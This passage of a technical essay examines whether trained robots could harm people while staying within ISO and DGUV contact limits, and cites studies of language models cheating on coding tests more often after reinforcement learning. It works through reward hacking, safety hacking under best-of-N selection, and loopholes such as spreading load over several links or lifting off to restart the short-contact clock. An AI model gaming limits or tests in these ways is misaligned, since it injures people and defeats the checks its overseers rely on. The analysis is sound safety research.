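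Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximizing a reward, but the theorem still applies under a contact budget. The proof only requires that policies can vary slightly in every direction, and policies strictly within a positive budget can. A task reward is therefore still hackable within the budget unless it ranks all these policies equally or ranks them as the designer would. Singha (2026) makes the same point less formally in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, saying that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward.

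The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot arm moves continuously. It also shows only that a misranked pair of policies exists. Training may never encounter that pair, and the difference in true value may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that results from training is good or bad.

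*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for the proxy and ending up with less true reward than a base policy earns. Leaning counts as hacking if the base policy waits, because leaning earns a true reward of 5 and waiting earns 8, but it counts as an improvement if the base policy stands still and earns nothing. The choice of base policy matters a great deal for physical safety because a robot that never moves rarely knocks anyone over, even though it does no useful work.

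### Safety hacking

A theorem in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) bears more directly on whether optimization will select harmful contact that the limits allow. The paper studies systems that generate N candidate outputs, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest reward score. It defines safety hacking as returning an output that passes the filter but violates the true safety criterion.

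This happens in two stages. The filter lets through some unsafe outputs, and the reward score then favors them. For robot contact, the filter corresponds to the contact limits, and the candidates are trajectories, meaning complete courses of movement. Let A be the permitted trajectories that are safe and B the permitted ones that are unsafe. For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single random trajectory belongs to A and scores above t, and define Ψ_B(t) likewise. Then

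P(unsafe choice) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A)ᴺ − (1 − Ψ_A − Ψ_B)ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no safe trajectory among the N samples scores above t. The second is the probability that no permitted trajectory, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The difference is the probability that at least one unsafe trajectory scores above t and no safe one does, in which case the system must pick an unsafe one.

If t is the highest score that any safe trajectory can reach, Ψ_A is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − Ψ_B)ᴺ. Ψ_B then covers only unsafe trajectories that outscore every safe one. If Ψ_B is 0.01, the probability of an unsafe choice is at least 0.63 with 100 samples and 0.99 with 500. If 1% of trajectories are permitted but unsafe, and only a tenth of those outscore every safe one, Ψ_B is 0.001 and the bound at 100 samples falls to about 0.10.

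The scores of safe and unsafe trajectories may also overlap all the way up. An unsafe choice still becomes certain as N grows if some rising series of thresholds t_N satisfies

N Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞

As the number of samples grows, the expected number of safe samples among the very highest scores falls toward zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward are arbitrarily small, yet an unsafe output still scores highest given enough samples.

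Their simulations test the conditions one at a time. In a toy problem, 39% of candidates were safe and permitted, 1% were unsafe and permitted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward score was much noisier for the unsafe group, so a few of its members scored very high. As the number of samples increased from one to 8,192, the share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When both groups had equally noisy scores, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples. When the filter permitted no unsafe candidates, the share was zero for every number of samples.

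The effect was much smaller with real language models. On 714 prompts, most of them designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When the researchers kept the same candidates and filter but used a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8%. With the same imperfect filter, unsafe choices therefore became more or less common depending on what the reward favored.

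In the toy problem, the unsafe outputs ranked highest because the score overrated them. A robot's task reward can favor harmful contact without any such error. Leaning on the person is faster, and the reward measures that speed correctly but doesn't account for the fall.

### From selection to training

The theorem covers selection among independent samples from a fixed source. These samples can be whole trajectories, but the theorem does not cover procedures that search step by step. It also does not cover training by gradient steps, because each update changes the policy that generates the next batch of trajectories. The result therefore applies to a trained robot only by analogy, and the figures of 0.63 and 0.99 do not apply.

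Training can be more or less likely than selection to find a harmful behavior. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that selection can only return something the original policy produced, while training can make a behavior common that was once too rare to sample. Wachi and colleagues likewise suspect that procedures with feedback amplify filter errors more strongly, though they have not shown it. But training can also get stuck on a mediocre behavior and never reach the harmful one. The distance a policy has moved from its starting point does not measure the danger. Wahi shows that a small change can be enough to reach a nearby exploit, while a large change may be harmless if the score stays accurate along the way.

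The Carnegie Mellon dressing robot that filters its movements by predicted force comes closest to the theorem's setting. But it chooses one movement at a time, so the theorem could apply at most to each choice, not to harm that builds up over a dressing session.

A serious objection to this argument is that the limits may permit very few contacts that could injure anyone. They are based on the load at which pain begins, and bruising starts at roughly three times that load.

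Strong selection can favor harmful behaviors even when they are a small share of the permitted set, provided they score best. In the toy problem, random choice picked unsafe candidates about 2.5% of the time, which was close to their share of the permitted set. But suppose that one trajectory in 10,000 is permitted, harmful and better-scoring than every harmless one. By the formula above, choosing the best of 30,000 independent samples gives a 95% chance of choosing such a trajectory. Robot training involves search on at least that scale. Bora's humanoid took about 660 million simulated steps on a single laptop, although those steps were not independent samples from a fixed policy.

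The objection holds if the margin leaves no harmful trajectories in the permitted set, or none that score better than the harmless ones. A factor of three may well achieve that for a single blunt contact. But the margin applies only to the force at one place during one contact, so it doesn't protect against harms that depend on something else, such as where the person lands.

### Do stronger optimizers exploit proxies more?

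Before 2025, the evidence came mostly from theory and simulated tasks. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that omits some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. In 2022, Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings, and Skalse and colleagues counted five in which reward hacking occurred. More capable agents exploited the faults more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behavior.

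One meaning of "stronger" is more training against a score, and two 2026 studies link such training to more cheating by language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but went through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. All of their training after the base stage differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed individual models through training and also found that cheating increased. One coding model cheated on 4% of programming problems at the start and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

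The other meaning is greater general ability, and there the results are mixed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the more capable models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. The gap also includes honest mistakes, which weaker models make more often. Letting an agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such studies, draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size.

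The three conditions help explain the mixed results. A more capable system is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at the intended solution, so it gains less from exploits. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks used more of them on harder versions, where the intended solution took more work. Closing off the shortcuts cut the exploit rate by 88% without reducing success. A robot with good navigation might get past the person in the kitchen faster by going around them than by pushing them aside, but in a crowded room, pushing might be faster.

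In theory, harm can also appear late in training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe conditions under which simple or random behavior is safe but a highly capable optimizer of the same imperfect objective causes disaster. They conclude that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still yields useful results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a milder version, in which high proxy scores reflect real quality early in training but not after the policy reaches unfamiliar territory. A robot that passes safety tests halfway through training could therefore still become harmful later.

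Most recent measurements of reward hacking come from language models that write code. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, notes that reward hacking is well studied in language models, but that robotics lacks a shared benchmark for how far training exploits a robot's checker. The language-model results support the general mechanism, but they don't show how often it occurs in robots that touch people.

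### Headroom, wrong limits and gaming

A policy can press people at 90 N under a 100 N limit without gaming the limit. A robot that steadies someone's back while they stand up may need all of that force, and the person may be glad of it. The robot is using headroom, the force that the limit is meant to leave available.

In other cases the limit itself is wrong. ISO's limit for sustained pressure on the abdomen is 3.5 times the Fraunhofer value. Any robot that pressed that hard, whether trained or programmed by hand, would hurt most people. Training does not cause this problem, and correcting the limit would solve it.

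A policy games the limits only if it does harm while staying within them and training favored that behavior because it scored better than a harmless alternative. A wrong limit can make this possible. ISO's limit for sustained pressure is higher on the abdomen (140 N/cm²) than on the breastbone (120 N/cm²), but the Fraunhofer volunteers felt pain at a lower pressure on the abdomen (40 N/cm², against 70 on the breastbone). A policy that gains from pressing hard would do better under the ISO limits by moving its contact from the breastbone to the abdomen, where pressing hurts more.

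Force readings can't be used to distinguish these cases, since all of them stay under the limit. The reward-model swap by Wachi and colleagues suggests a better test, which is to keep the limits fixed and change only the reward. If the kitchen robot stops leaning on people once speed is no longer rewarded, the reward was causing the leaning. If it keeps leaning, it may never have learned another way past. The test also needs a separate measure of harm, such as whether the person lost their balance. Otherwise, harmful leaning will look the same as harmless use of the force the limits allow.

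## Can spreading the load cause harm within the limits?

Besides moving its contact to a body part with a higher limit, a policy that gains from pressing hard could widen the contact, for instance by leaning on someone with a forearm instead of a fingertip. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same push then produces less pressure. If the training cost includes only pressure, a wider contact permits a harder push:

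F_max = p_lim × A

Here p_lim is the pressure limit and A is the contact area. Doubling the area doubles the permitted force. The permitted speed is proportional to the force, so it doubles too. The energy that goes into the tissue is F² / (2k), so it quadruples.

Zanella and colleagues present it as legitimate for a robot to move faster when its contact with a person is spread over a larger area. In their example, a robot that touches a person over 2 cm² may move twice as fast as one that touches over 1 cm². They also point out that the literature lacks controllers that actively manage contact area. A learned policy could come to manage it without anyone designing it to, because the arm's posture determines which part of the robot touches the person.

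### The force limit stops the gain

The standards limit force as well as pressure. Behrens and Pliske draw the two limits as a single curve, which rises in a straight line with area and then stays flat:

F_max = the smaller of F_lim and p_lim × A

The line meets the flat part at A = F_lim / p_lim. For sustained contact with the chest, the DGUV guidance lists a force limit of 140 N and a pressure limit of 120 N/cm² at the breastbone. The gain therefore stops at about 1.2 cm², roughly the size of a shirt button. Both limits double for transient contact, so the crossover stays at the same area.

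The table applies this to the robot from the earlier breastbone example, which has an effective mass of 12 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the chest a mass of 40 kg, as in that example.

| Contact area (cm²) | Force, pressure limit only (N) | Speed, pressure limit only (m/s) | Energy, pressure limit only (J) | Force, both limits (N) | Speed, both limits (m/s) |
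|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 60 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 120 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 240 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 140 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 480 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 140 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 29 | 140 | 0.29 |

With only a pressure limit, the robot could press on a 10 cm² patch, which is smaller than the palm of a hand, with the weight of a heavy adult, and a penalty based on pressure alone would be zero. The spring model predicts that the breastbone would move in by 48 mm, but the model is unreliable at that depth and ignores the extra tissue that a wider contact has to deform.

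In practice the crossover comes at a somewhat larger area, because the pressure limit applies to the highest pressure in the contact. If that peak is twice the average, the gain stops at 2.3 cm² instead of 1.2 cm². Most contacts with a robot's arm or body are still larger than that, so they reach the force limit before the pressure limit.

Zanella and colleagues describe the tabulated force limits as values worked out for a contact area of at most 1 cm², and advise engineers to adjust them when they know the real area, which would weaken the protection the limits provide. According to the DGUV guidance, the force limits come from a review of 180 publications on injury and mark the point below which even minor injuries should not occur. DGUV's own institute carried out the review, so its account is more likely to be right. The crossovers on the trunk do all lie between 0.8 and 1.3 cm², which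 may be why the force limits look like pressure limits multiplied by 1 cm². If the force limits were set to protect deeper tissue, raising them in proportion to area would defeat their purpose.

The unpublished draft technical report from ISO does not allow such a gain. Its limits for sustained contact are 22 N and 28 N/cm², or 43 N and 54 N/cm² for contacts that happen at most once a day. In each pair, the two limits permit the same force at a contact area of about 0.8 cm², and above it, the force limit is the stricter one. That is also the smallest area the draft allows an assessor to use. The draft sets its energy limits for bumps per square centimetre, so the permitted energy grows with area, but the force limits still apply.

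A single wide contact can hurt even within the current force limit. When the Fraunhofer team pressed its foam disc slowly against volunteers' breastbones, half of the 200 pain-onset readings were 59 N or lower, and the highest was 158 N. Nearly everyone would therefore be in pain at the 140 N limit. This harm comes from a limit that is set too high, not from a policy gaming it. A policy can get around the limits by spreading the load only when the robot makes several contacts at once.

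### Adding up regions and links

Suppose a robot holds a person with six of its links, the rigid segments between its joints. Each link presses with 50 N over 20 cm², so the total is 300 N, roughly the weight of a 30 kg child. In hold A, all six links press on the chest. In hold B, two press on the chest, two on the abdomen and two on the pelvis. The force limits for sustained contact are 140 N for the chest, 110 N for the abdomen and 180 N for the pelvis.

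| What the training program compares with a limit | Hold A | Hold B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pressure at each contact | 2.5 N/cm², kept | 2.5 N/cm², kept |
| Force at each link | 50 N, kept | 50 N, kept |
| Force added up within each body region | 300 N on the chest, broken | 100 N on each region, kept |
| Force added up over the whole body | 300 N, no limit exists | 300 N, no limit exists |

Hold A fails a check that adds up the force within each region. But the standard test measures one contact at a time, so a training program that copies the test would check each link separately and pass both holds. Hold B passes even when the force is added up within each region. If all three regions were loaded to their limits, the total force could reach 430 N. With the lower values that Behrens and Pliske recommend for the breastbone, abdomen and pelvic bone, the total would be 250 N.

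These totals can be harmless. A mattress supports a person's whole weight across their back and legs, and a robot that lifts someone out of bed has to supply a similar force. The harm depends on where the load acts, how long it lasts and whether the person can get away from it. For example, a load on the chest or abdomen can restrict breathing, while a load on the thighs does not.

A penalty based on net force would miss a squeeze, just as the dressing robot's gripper can miss a tight sleeve. If two robot arms press on someone from opposite sides with 100 N each, the net force is zero, but the person's body is under 100 N of compression. Adding the sizes of the two forces would give 200 N, which overstates the compression but at least registers it.

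### GentleHumanoid

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, to follow recorded human movements while giving way when someone touches it. The robot's limits apply to each link. They tested it on hugging, helping a person stand up and holding a balloon.

The training program models six links, the two shoulders, elbows and hands, as small masses. A virtual spring and damper pull each one toward the position it should have in the target movement:

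f_drive = K_p (x_target − x) + K_d (v_target − v)

Here x and v are the link's position and velocity, and K_p and K_d set the strength of the spring and the damper. When this driving force exceeds a cap, the program scales it down to the cap. The cap varies between 5 and 15 N during training, and the policy receives its current value as an input so a user can choose a value later. The spring reaches the cap when the link is 5 cm from its target. With a cap of 10 N, someone who holds the robot's hand half a metre from its target therefore feels no more force than at 5 cm, at least in the model.

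The program also simulates contact. Forces act on all six links 15% of the time and on one arm or one link 45% of the time, and nothing touches the robot the remaining 40%. Training rewards the policy for moving as the model would and for matching the contact forces the model predicts, and penalizes it when the contact force at a link exceeds the cap by more than 10 N.

The cap therefore limits a virtual force and affects real contact only indirectly. When a link in the model rests against a person, the contact force balances the driving force, so capping the driving force also limits the contact force. On the real robot, this holds only to the extent that the policy imitates the model. Lu and colleagues report that real forces occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N.

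They justify the range of 5 to 15 N by the pressure it produces, which is 3 to 9 kPa (at most about 1 N/cm²) over a realistic hugging contact of about 16 cm². In measurements of children's hugs, which they use for comparison, soft hugs stayed below 7 kPa and strong ones reached about 18 kPa. The comparison is reassuring for each contact, but it does not cover the total load. At 15 N each, six links could apply 90 N. If all six pulled the person toward the robot, its torso, which is not one of the capped links, would push back with 90 N.

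Even 90 N is within ISO's limit for the chest, and it equals the lower limit that Behrens and Pliske propose for a blunt contact at one spot on the breastbone. Spread over several places, it would probably be comfortable for a healthy adult. But if an engineer used the same design and raised each link's cap to the 140 N chest limit, six links could apply a total of 840 N. The training does limit net force to 30 N, but this limit applies to the simulated pushes on the robot. Opposing pushes also cancel out in that sum, so the limit would not prevent squeezing.

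GentleHumanoid's measured forces were low in a simulation where an external force pulled against the robot's hugging posture, much as a person might try to break free. The force settled at about 10 N at the hand and stayed at about 7 to 10 N at the elbow and shoulder. A policy trained without any contact forces exceeded 20 N at the hand, and one trained with strong pushes at the hands exceeded 13 N. If both of GentleHumanoid's arms behaved alike, the two hands, elbows and shoulders together would have applied roughly 50 to 60 N.

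Lu and colleagues first tested the real robot by moving its wrist with a handheld force gauge. The policy trained with strong pushes resisted with up to 51 N, and the one trained without them resisted with up to 25 N. GentleHumanoid, with its cap set to 10 N, gave way at about 10 N in different postures. The robot then hugged a mannequin that wore pads with 40 pressure sensors around its waist. The researchers moved the mannequin out of position and repeated the hug. GentleHumanoid's forces stayed moderate and steady in both cases, while the other policies produced high local peaks, rising forces or failed hugs. The pads could not measure load on the chest or shoulders, so the test does not give the total force of a hug.

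The paper reports no gaming, and the reward does little to encourage it. The policy scores well by following a movement gently, and pressing with more links does not raise its score. Two of the three conditions for gaming are therefore met, since some load goes unmeasured and the robot could apply it, but the third is missing because doing so would not increase the reward. If the reward were instead for getting a person out of a chair, and the person needed 200 N of support while each link could supply only 40 N, training would favor using at least five links. It would not discourage placing them on the ribs unless the designer made it do so. This is an inference from how the cost terms work, and a well-designed lift may use the same five links safely.

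### Pain under wider contact

In the Fraunhofer impact tests, spreading an impact over a larger area raised the force at which pain began, but by a smaller factor than the area. The same 20 people took impacts on the breastbone from the metal square, which has an area of about 2 cm², and from the foam disc, which has about 7 cm². The disc's area was 3.6 times as large, but the median force at pain onset was only 1.6 times as large, rising from 43 N to 68 N. If pain depended only on pressure, the force would have risen in proportion to the area. Instead, the average pressure at which pain began fell from about 22 to 10 N/cm².

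The pattern was similar elsewhere on the body, where the disc raised the median pain threshold by a factor of 2.4 at the back of the dominant hand, by 1.4 at the abdomen and not at all at the lower back. The comparison is imperfect because the disc was soft as well as wide and does not lie flat on a finger or a shin. But softness should have raised the threshold further, so area alone probably had an even smaller effect. The tests used brief impacts from a moving mass, so the results apply directly to a robot that bumps into someone.

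Behrens and Pliske attribute the effect to how the spinal cord combines signals from pain nerves. It passes a signal on when their sum exceeds a threshold, so a few strong signals or many weak ones can be enough. *Spatial summation of pain is associated with pain expectations* describes the same effect across many experiments. As the painful area grows, the pain increases and a weaker stimulus can cause it.

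Separate contacts can add up in this way too, which matters for a robot that touches someone with several links at once. But in the experiments the paper cites, the effect disappeared when the areas were more than 10 cm apart for heat and more than 30 cm apart for cold. The distance for pressure may be different. Two robot fingers on one forearm could plausibly hurt more than either would alone, while a hand on the shoulder and another on the hip probably would not.

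Studies with inflatable cuffs show that low pressure can cause pain when it covers a very large area. *Pain profiles and variability in temporal summation of pain* used cuffs 13 cm wide around the lower leg. The pressure rose by 1 kPa per second until the person stopped it, up to a maximum of 96.5 kPa, or slightly less than 10 N/cm². Researchers use this range to find both the pressure at which pain begins and the most a person will tolerate. ISO's limit for sustained pressure on the calf is 210 N/cm², more than 20 times the cuff's maximum.

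A robot that wraps a hand, a strap or a tight sleeve around a limb creates a similar situation. Pressure limits based on tests with a small probe offer almost no protection there. A force limit would help only if the robot added up the inward force all the way around the limb. The cuff takes up to 90 seconds to inflate, so these results apply to holding and dressing, not to bumps.

### Breathing under a spread load

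A load on the chest can also be dangerous without hurting much. *Exploring the Consequences of Crowd Compression Through Physics-Based Simulation* cites the researcher Fruin's explanation that virtually all crowd deaths result from compressive asphyxia rather than trampling. In compressive asphyxia, pressure on the body prevents the lungs from filling. These deaths show that a spread load can kill without a blow, but not that a robot within contact limits could do the same, because many bodies pushing at once can produce far more force than such a robot.

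In *Safety and applicability of a pre-stage public access ventilator for trained laypersons*, researchers tested a simple breathing machine on volunteers lying on their backs. To make the lungs harder to inflate, they placed 14 kg of weights on each person's chest, a force of 137 N, just under the chest's force limit. Spread over 100 cm², for example, that would be about 1.4 N/cm², roughly 1% of the pressure limit at the breastbone. The volunteers carried this load during three one-minute tests, with a physician present. A sustained load of this size can therefore make breathing measurably harder, though the study gives no evidence that it injures healthy people within a few minutes.

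In *Thoracic weighting of restrained subjects during exhaustion recovery*, Campbell, Dakin and colleagues (2021) studied longer-lasting loads to understand deaths during police restraint, in which officers hold someone down with their body weight. Volunteers lay face down for five minutes with a weight on their backs, cycled hard for up to ten minutes, and then lay under the weight for another five. The researchers tracked the air in the volunteers' lungs with electrodes around the chest and analyzed data from 17 people.

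In the first minute under the weight, the volunteers breathed about 13% less air than when they lay face down without it, and this did not improve over the next four minutes. After the exercise, the air left in the lungs after each breath out kept falling in people with their hands behind their back or head, by 13 to 14% of a normal resting breath every minute, but hardly changed in people with their arms at their sides. Campbell and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that breathing took more effort. The volunteers found the test uncomfortable but tolerable, and all stayed fully alert.

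The groups were small, with five or six people in each posture, and scientists still disagree about how often restraint of this kind causes death. The experiment was not designed to find a safe force, so it cannot be used to set a robot's limit. It is relevant because the effect depended on the person's posture and recent exertion and, in some postures, grew with each minute. A cost function that checks only the force at each moment does not account for posture, exertion or duration. A care robot that leans across someone's chest while turning them in bed could hold the same permitted force for one second or ten minutes, and the cost would be zero either way.

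A robot could press on the chest and abdomen with a combined sustained force of 250 N without exceeding the limit for either. That is nearly twice the weight on the volunteers in the ventilator study. Both regions move when a person breathes, but none of these experiments loaded both to their limits at once, so the effect on breathing is unknown. Frail people, who are the most likely to need a care robot, would probably tolerate less than healthy volunteers.

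### Low pressure for a long time

Pressure sores develop when people lie or sit in one position for a long time, often at pressures that would not hurt in a brief test. People who can feel discomfort and move usually shift their weight before damage occurs. Someone who is paralyzed, sedated or held in place by a robot may be unable to.

The contact limits are a poor guide to the risk from low loads that last a long time. The Mainz and Fraunhofer tests stopped at pain onset, so neither team learned how long a lower load stays safe. Zanella and colleagues say that using pain thresholds to prevent injury assumes that pressure below the threshold causes no physical injury. That assumption is reasonable for a bump or a short press, but doubtful for a load that lasts for hours. They also note that existing standards do not address strain and overuse injuries from prolonged contact.

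None of the experiments described above measured tissue damage from low pressure over hours, so they don't establish how long a robot can safely apply a given pressure. This gap matters little for factory robots that touch workers briefly, but more for wearable robots and robots that support a patient's weight or hold a limb in position.

### When wide, soft contact is safer

Engineers have good reasons to make robots wide and soft. In an example from Zanella and colleagues, a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball that delivers the same energy causes dull pain or none. The DGUV guidance recommends rounded edges, padding and larger surfaces for robots that exceed the pressure limits.

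Padding also lowers the peak force of a collision. A pad and the flesh beneath it act like two springs in a row, which together are softer than either alone. If a pad is as stiff as the chest, at 25 N/mm, the combined stiffness is 12.5 N/mm. Peak force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so the 12 kg robot moving at 0.29 m/s would hit the chest with 99 N instead of 140 N. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies this kind of correction to the standard's speed limits for two commercial robot arms and compares the results with measured collisions.

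Padding clearly helps when the robot keeps the same speed and total force. But training a policy to work quickly within a force limit rewards it for using up the margin that the padding creates. The padded robot could speed up to 0.41 m/s before the peak force on the person reached 140 N again, and it would then carry 41% more momentum.

A single brief contact is usually safer when it is wide and soft, provided the robot does not move faster or press harder as a result. This advantage is much less certain when several of the robot's links press at once, when the load restricts breathing, or when the person cannot move away for minutes or hours.

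## Can many brief contacts add up to harm?

The limits allow a robot to hit someone about twice as hard in a brief contact as in a sustained one, and the higher limit applies to each contact separately. If training penalizes only peak force, the two-hundredth contact is penalized no more than an equally hard first one.

Suppose a robot taps someone on the chest with its forearm. The DGUV guidance gives the chest a sustained limit of 140 N and doubles it for transient contact, so each tap may reach 280 N. This robot stays at 250 N. The force rises and falls as half a sine wave lasting 50 milliseconds, and the impulse is

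(2/π) × 250 × 0.05 ≈ 8 N s

A robot that taps a person four times a second for one minute delivers 240 taps, with a total impulse of about 1,900 N s. A cost function that penalizes only force above 280 N stays at zero for all 240 taps, while a single contact at 290 N counts as a violation.

Such taps are physically plausible. In the spring model, a robot with an effective mass of 7.5 kg produces one by hitting a 40 kg chest at 0.63 m/s. The robot then has a fifth of a second to rebound, reverse and hit the chest again, which requires an acceleration of roughly 5 m/s².

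Total impulse is a poor measure of damage. A steady push of 32 N for a minute delivers the same impulse, and a chair delivers about twenty times as much in that time to the person sitting in it. Any harm would come from the 240 separate peaks.

But even one of these 250 N taps would have hurt every volunteer in the Fraunhofer impact tests with the foam disc, where the highest pain threshold at the breastbone was 240 N. That harm comes from a limit that is too high. To isolate the effect of repetition, we can use the measured limit of 110 N and taps of 100 N. The 240 taps then deliver about 760 N s, again with no penalty. A single tap would still have caused slight pain in over half the volunteers, since the median threshold was 68 N.

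The limits are meant for rare accidents, in which slight pain may be acceptable. DGUV tells designers to keep contact to a minimum. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a test protocol from a European project on robot safety, defines unintended contact as accidental touching due to failure or misuse. Training can make contact a routine part of the task rather than an accident.

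A policy would learn to make repeated brief contacts only if they earned more reward. One possible reason they would is that brief contact has a higher force limit. A robot that needs 200 N to free a jammed sleeve cannot pull steadily on a body part with a sustained limit of 140 N, but it can tug in bursts. A reward like ContactRL's, which favors gentle touch, could also encourage repeated contact.

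### Restarting the half-second clock

Under the COVR protocol, the transient phase lasts 500 milliseconds from first touch, and the quasi-static phase follows. A robot pressing on someone's chest at 250 N would have to drop to 140 N after those 500 milliseconds. If it lifts off briefly just before then, the next touch counts as a new contact and starts another 500-millisecond transient phase.

If a robot alternates 0.49 seconds of pressing with 0.01 seconds of release, the average force is 245 N, 75% above the sustained limit. In a training program with time steps of 0.1 seconds, each release would have to last at least one step, but pressing for four steps and releasing for one still averages 200 N. In either case, the person's chest would have little time to recover.

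This can only happen to someone braced against something, such as a bed or a wall. Otherwise, a force of 250 N for 0.49 seconds would accelerate an 80 kg person to about 1.5 m/s, and the contact would become a shove.

Whether a braced person has any protection depends on how the engineer reads the standard. If the contact type depends on whether the body part can recoil, contact with a braced person is quasi-static from the start, and lifting off doesn't give the robot a higher limit. But the DGUV procedure for clamping allows an initial peak up to the short-term limit. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) also says clamping can have a transient phase followed by a quasi-static one. A training program that copies this division and restarts the clock at every touch would let the robot keep using the short-term limit by repeatedly lifting off.

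### How standards treat repetition

Risk assessment does take frequency into account. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, an assessor considers how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. A robot that bumps a worker every few minutes should therefore get a higher risk rating than one that does so once a year, but the rating does not change the permitted force. The assessor also has to estimate how often contact will happen. The robot's path is enough for this estimate if its program is fixed, but the contact frequency of a learned policy depends on the behavior that training produced and can change after retraining.

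The measurements do not account for how often contact occurs. ISO's *Robotics* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) covers how to measure and analyze force and pressure when a robot touches a person. It does not cover friction, shearing or falls, and it gives no method for identifying contact hazards. An assessor therefore has to recognize repeated contact as a hazard before taking measurements.

The COVR protocol shows what a tester does with the recorded force:

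- Sample the force at least 1,000 times a second.
- Remove frequencies above 200 Hz with a low-pass filter.
- Find the highest force in the first half second.
- Scale it down, because a bolted instrument cannot move away as a person would.
- Run the test three times to allow for variation, and compare the highest result with the limit.

In the protocol's worked example, three impacts measure 185, 187 and 191 N after scaling, and the tester reports the highest, 191 N. The robot stops after each impact while the tester resets the equipment, so the test cannot show whether a policy would make the robot hit a person again.

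The results don't show repeated contacts because the tester keeps only the maximum. Filtering is a smaller problem. The DGUV guidance sets a lower cutoff, 100 Hz, but a 50-millisecond tap passes through either filter almost unchanged. A 100 Hz filter would cut the height of a two-millisecond spike by more than half, but according to DGUV, even very fast contacts normally contain frequencies only up to about 100 Hz.

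ISO's unpublished draft technical report does limit repetition. It caps impacts at 44 N if they can happen at any frequency, and at 120 N if they happen once a day. The 44 N limit rules out the series of 100 N taps, and the 120 N limit would allow only the first tap. To apply the daily limit, a robot would have to recognize each person and record when it last touched them.

The ISO draft also sets a limit on shear stress (the sideways force per unit of skin area) that falls as contact continues. It allows 5 N/cm² for a single sliding contact and 2.5 N/cm² for rubbing that lasts more than 30 minutes. Between the two, the limit follows a curve based on one-second rubs with no pause between them.

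An earlier draft from 2018 sorted impacts into high-frequency, occasional and rare contact. According to an extract in *ISO/DIS 21260:2018* by Certifico, an Italian publisher of safety information, high frequency meant more than one contact an hour with the same person, averaged over eight hours. Above one contact a minute, the draft required protective clothing or halved the limits for bare skin, to prevent local skin damage.

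The averaging period would matter a great deal for a learned policy. If an assessor averaged the contacts over an eight-hour shift, 240 taps in one minute would average one every two minutes, and the halving rule would not apply. A training budget based on that average would still allow the robot to deliver its taps in a burst. The halving rule has no force today, however. ISO's European counterpart has abandoned its version of the 2018 draft, and the later technical report replaced the hourly and weekly groups with the simpler daily rule.

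### Pain that builds with repetition

When a painful stimulus repeats quickly, each repetition can hurt more than the last, even though the stimulus stays the same. Researchers call this temporal summation. It generally requires repetition at least every three seconds or so, and four taps a second is well above that rate. The pain usually builds over the first several stimuli before leveling off.

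Behrens and Pliske cite two studies of temporal summation, but to support other points. In 1997, Vierck and colleagues studied temporal summation by briefly touching hairless skin with a heated probe. In 2002, Sarlani and Greenspan used mechanical stimuli and reported a difference between men and women. This matters because the Fraunhofer report recommends the same contact limits for both sexes.

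Because of temporal summation, a limit based on the first painful impact may be too high for the tenth. Temporal summation also casts some doubt on the ISO draft's claim that impacts up to 44 N stay below the pain limit at any frequency. The lowest threshold at the breastbone in the Fraunhofer impact tests was 15 N, so a single 44 N tap there hurts some people, and repeated taps could hurt them more. But pain can increase without tissue damage, and this kind of increase normally fades soon after the stimulus stops.

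The Fraunhofer impact tests involved repeated contact with volunteers but were not designed to measure the effect of repetition. The pendulum had thirty starting heights, with finer steps between them, so a series could include dozens of impacts on the same spot. Because the force rose each time, the results cannot show how much of the pain came from repetition rather than the greater force. The measured thresholds are too low for a first bump, and therefore cautious, if earlier impacts made the spot more sensitive, but too high if they dulled it.

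Behrens and Pliske address this question in one sentence, which contains a double negative. Its literal meaning is that other research gives no clear evidence that successive brief impacts leave the pain threshold unchanged. They may have meant the opposite, since they went on to use successive impacts.

Their clamping tests could provide a rough check. About 40 volunteers received five presses at each location, and comparing the first reading with the fifth would show whether the threshold shifted. But the presses were slow, so a direct test of tapping would keep the force constant and vary the number of taps and the time between them.

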